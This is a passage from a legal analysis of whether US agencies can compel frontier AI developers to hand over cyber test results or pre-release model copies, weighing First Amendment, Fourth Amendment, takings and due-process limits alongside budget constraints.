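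An agency could reduce this risk by asking developers for facts instead of opinions. For example, it could ask in how many of ten attempts the model broke into a simulated network. If it asked whether the model poses an unacceptable danger to hospitals, the developer would have to give an opinion that could embarrass it. The factual answer is also more useful to a tester, since it doesn't depend on how worried the company's managers are.

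The government's best answer to a speech challenge is that companies routinely give regulators confidential information about taxes, accidents and product safety. A private report to BIS doesn't force a developer to criticize its own product in public. But confidentiality may not be enough, because the California law at issue in *NetChoice* also kept companies' assessments confidential.

A pending case may clarify the rules for AI. xAI sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law but applied a stricter test than *Zauderer*, asking whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. The judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win. xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, whose decision would bind federal courts in California.

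### Is delaying a release a prior restraint?

Courts are most suspicious of orders that block speech before it happens. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A separate line of cases lets officials require a license for some kinds of expression, but only with safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. Mark and Scher summarize the safeguards as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

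If publishing a model or offering it to customers counts as protected speech, a compulsory 30-day hold would have to meet these standards. The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 would be a serious problem because a developer couldn't tell what its model had to do to be released, and a hold that officials could extend at will would be worse.

The government would reply that a cyber test concerns what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. Courts are more lenient toward rules that don't depend on a speaker's message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large events in city parks without requiring all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still expected adequate standards for permit decisions. Even if a judge treated a cyber test as a restriction on content, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*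 (2010), which let Congress ban training and advice for terrorist groups without proof that any particular advice would lead to an attack.

### Are code, weights and answers speech?

Courts don't treat software simply as speech or as a machine. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption source code. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the code was expressive, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system lacked adequate safeguards. The decision isn't binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

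In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. That could strengthen the government's case for regulating a program used mainly to break into computers.

Mark and Scher argue that the algorithms engineers write to train a model are probably protected speech but that its weights aren't. They compare weights to object code, which is reasonable because weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. But the Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* expressly left open whether object code is protected; it did not deny it protection, as they write. Law professor Peter Salib, who argues that AI outputs aren't protected speech, similarly writes that AI systems learn their code during training and that this code is too complex for a person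 to interpret.

The developer has a better argument about what its model writes. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, criticizes a judge who wasn't persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". People use models to write essays and political arguments, and the First Amendment also protects their right to receive information. But in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court declined to protect software that gave customers buy and sell instructions, because the seller expected customers to follow them mechanically. Exploit code that runs without human judgment seems even further from speech.

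A court might therefore protect many of a model's answers and still uphold a narrow test of its hacking ability. A ban on offering the whole model would be harder to justify, since it would also block much ordinary writing.

### When does a request become coercion?

Officials sometimes ask for something they could not lawfully order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court ruled that its system of informal censorship was unlawful.

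The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with the NRA. All nine justices agreed that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not use threats to punish or suppress its speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

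OpenAI could plausibly have made a similar argument about the GPT-5.6 launch, since the administration's request came so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that "voluntary" measures may strongly influence companies when the government is a major customer. Arnold & Porter also warned that standards from the voluntary framework could later become regulatory or procurement requirements.

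The government's best defense is that it made a request for a security reason and OpenAI agreed. There is no public evidence that officials told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. OpenAI would also have to show that the pressure targeted protected speech. A threat over access to model weights might not meet that requirement, although a threat over a company's public criticism of the president clearly would.

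### Subpoenas and inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, but it leaves agencies a lot of room to demand documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand that salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier order. An agency needs only legal authority to inquire and a reasonably definite request for information relevant to its purpose. It doesn't have to suspect a violation, and a corporation can't refuse because its records might incriminate it.

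A request for existing cyber test results fits this rule well, while one for "all communications about AI safety" would be easier to challenge because it covers far more than officials need.

The company must also have a chance to object before it faces punishment for refusing. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand or face arrest. The Court held that hotels must first be able to have a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, review the demand. It recognized an exception for a few closely regulated industries, including liquor, firearms and mining, but frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation.

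Officials can usually satisfy *Patel* by issuing a subpoena and going to court if the developer resists. A demand to open a data center to inspectors within an hour, backed by criminal penalties, would be much riskier. The government may need a warrant for a compulsory inspection, as it does for many workplace safety inspections. An agency can get one without evidence of a specific violation if it chooses sites under a neutral plan.

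These rules apply less clearly to a copy of a model. Officials could describe the weights as a file and demand them by subpoena. A developer would answer that running a model for weeks with its safeguards off is closer to searching a laboratory than reading its records. The government's best response would be to get a court order before testing the model and to run the tests on the developer's own computers.

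### Trade secrets and due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to disclose some of it and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court ruled that such disclosure or use could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law guaranteed its confidentiality. Monsanto's claim was much weaker for data it submitted without that guarantee.

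A promise of confidentiality makes developers more willing to cooperate but also gives them a stronger claim if officials break it. Giving test results only to BIS would probably not be a taking. If officials passed a developer's testing methods or model weights to its rivals, the developer could seek compensation, and the amount could be very large for weights.

The government has a good answer to a takings claim if it keeps the information secret and uses it only for testing. It can also argue that a company usually has to sue for money afterward and can't block the order in advance. But *Monsanto* gives less support for requiring a developer to provide its model as a condition of permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court rejected the idea that selling raisins was a special government benefit for which the government could make farmers give up part of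 their crop. A developer could argue the same about selling software.

Due process also requires the government to show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, which is the duty behind the Hesai ruling. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied that duty even to a presidential order requiring a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. If the NSA classified a model as a covered frontier model and that ever triggered a compulsory hold, the developer could ask for a similar chance to see the evidence and respond. Officials would find it hard to avoid this duty by claiming an emergency for every release.

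### Money and staff

An agency with clear legal authority still can't test a model without money and people. Suppose six developers each release a new frontier model every two months, and the government tests each model for 30 days. It would test 36 models a year, about three at a time. If CAISI spent its entire $10 million budget on this testing, it would have less than $280,000 per model.

Developers can supply some of the computing power, as Anthropic has promised. But federal law limits agencies' ability to accept free services, and relying on a company for computing power makes testers less independent of it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the DPA lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more, though that power would lapse with most of the Act.

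Government funding also runs out on December 11. During a shutdown, agencies must generally send staff home unless their work protects life or property. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the testing period in Executive Order 14409. Some testers might qualify as essential, but a compulsory system would need a rule for what happens to a model awaiting testing if its testers are sent home.

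### Two orders compared

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 20, and on June 1 BIS sends it an order under section 705 of the DPA. The order might give the developer 30 days to hand over all the cyber test results it already has. Or it might require the developer to give CAISI a working copy of the model, with the safeguards off, at least 30 days before release.

| Legal issue | Existing test results | Model 30 days before release |
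|---|---|---|
| Authority under section 705 | Strong, because the section covers reports and records | Weak, because the section doesn't mention testing products |
| Major questions doctrine | Low risk, given decades of industrial surveys | High risk if officials apply it to every frontier model |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | No approval needed for one company | Probably no approval needed if officials run the tests |
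| First Amendment | Low risk if the questions are factual | Serious risk, because the order delays a release |
| Fourth Amendment | An ordinary subpoena should be enough | Officials may need a warrant |
| Trade secrets | Moderate risk if officials share the results | Higher risk, because a leak could expose the whole model |

The order for test results is easier to defend mainly because Congress wrote section 705 to let the government collect information. A judge could uphold the order without deciding whether AI models are speech or whether running one is a search. The order also doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model on June 20. If BIS asked for too much, the judge could narrow the request and enforce the rest.

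The other order would delay the launch even if the developer cooperated at once. If the developer handed over the model on June 1, it would have to wait until July 1 to release it, 11 days later than planned. BIS would need authority for that delay as well as for the test, and section 705 doesn't mention stopping a sale. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order immediately, and a judge would probably take the request seriously, because the developer can't recover the lost time if it wins months later.

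BIS could make the second order more defensible by dropping the 30-day hold. It could instead ask for supervised access on the developer's computers as soon as the model was ready, explain which capabilities it wanted to measure, and give the developer time to object in court. These changes would remove most of the prior-restraint problem and reduce the risk of theft. BIS would still need to persuade a judge that the power to inspect property includes experimenting on it. Without the hold, officials might not finish their tests before the model went on sale.
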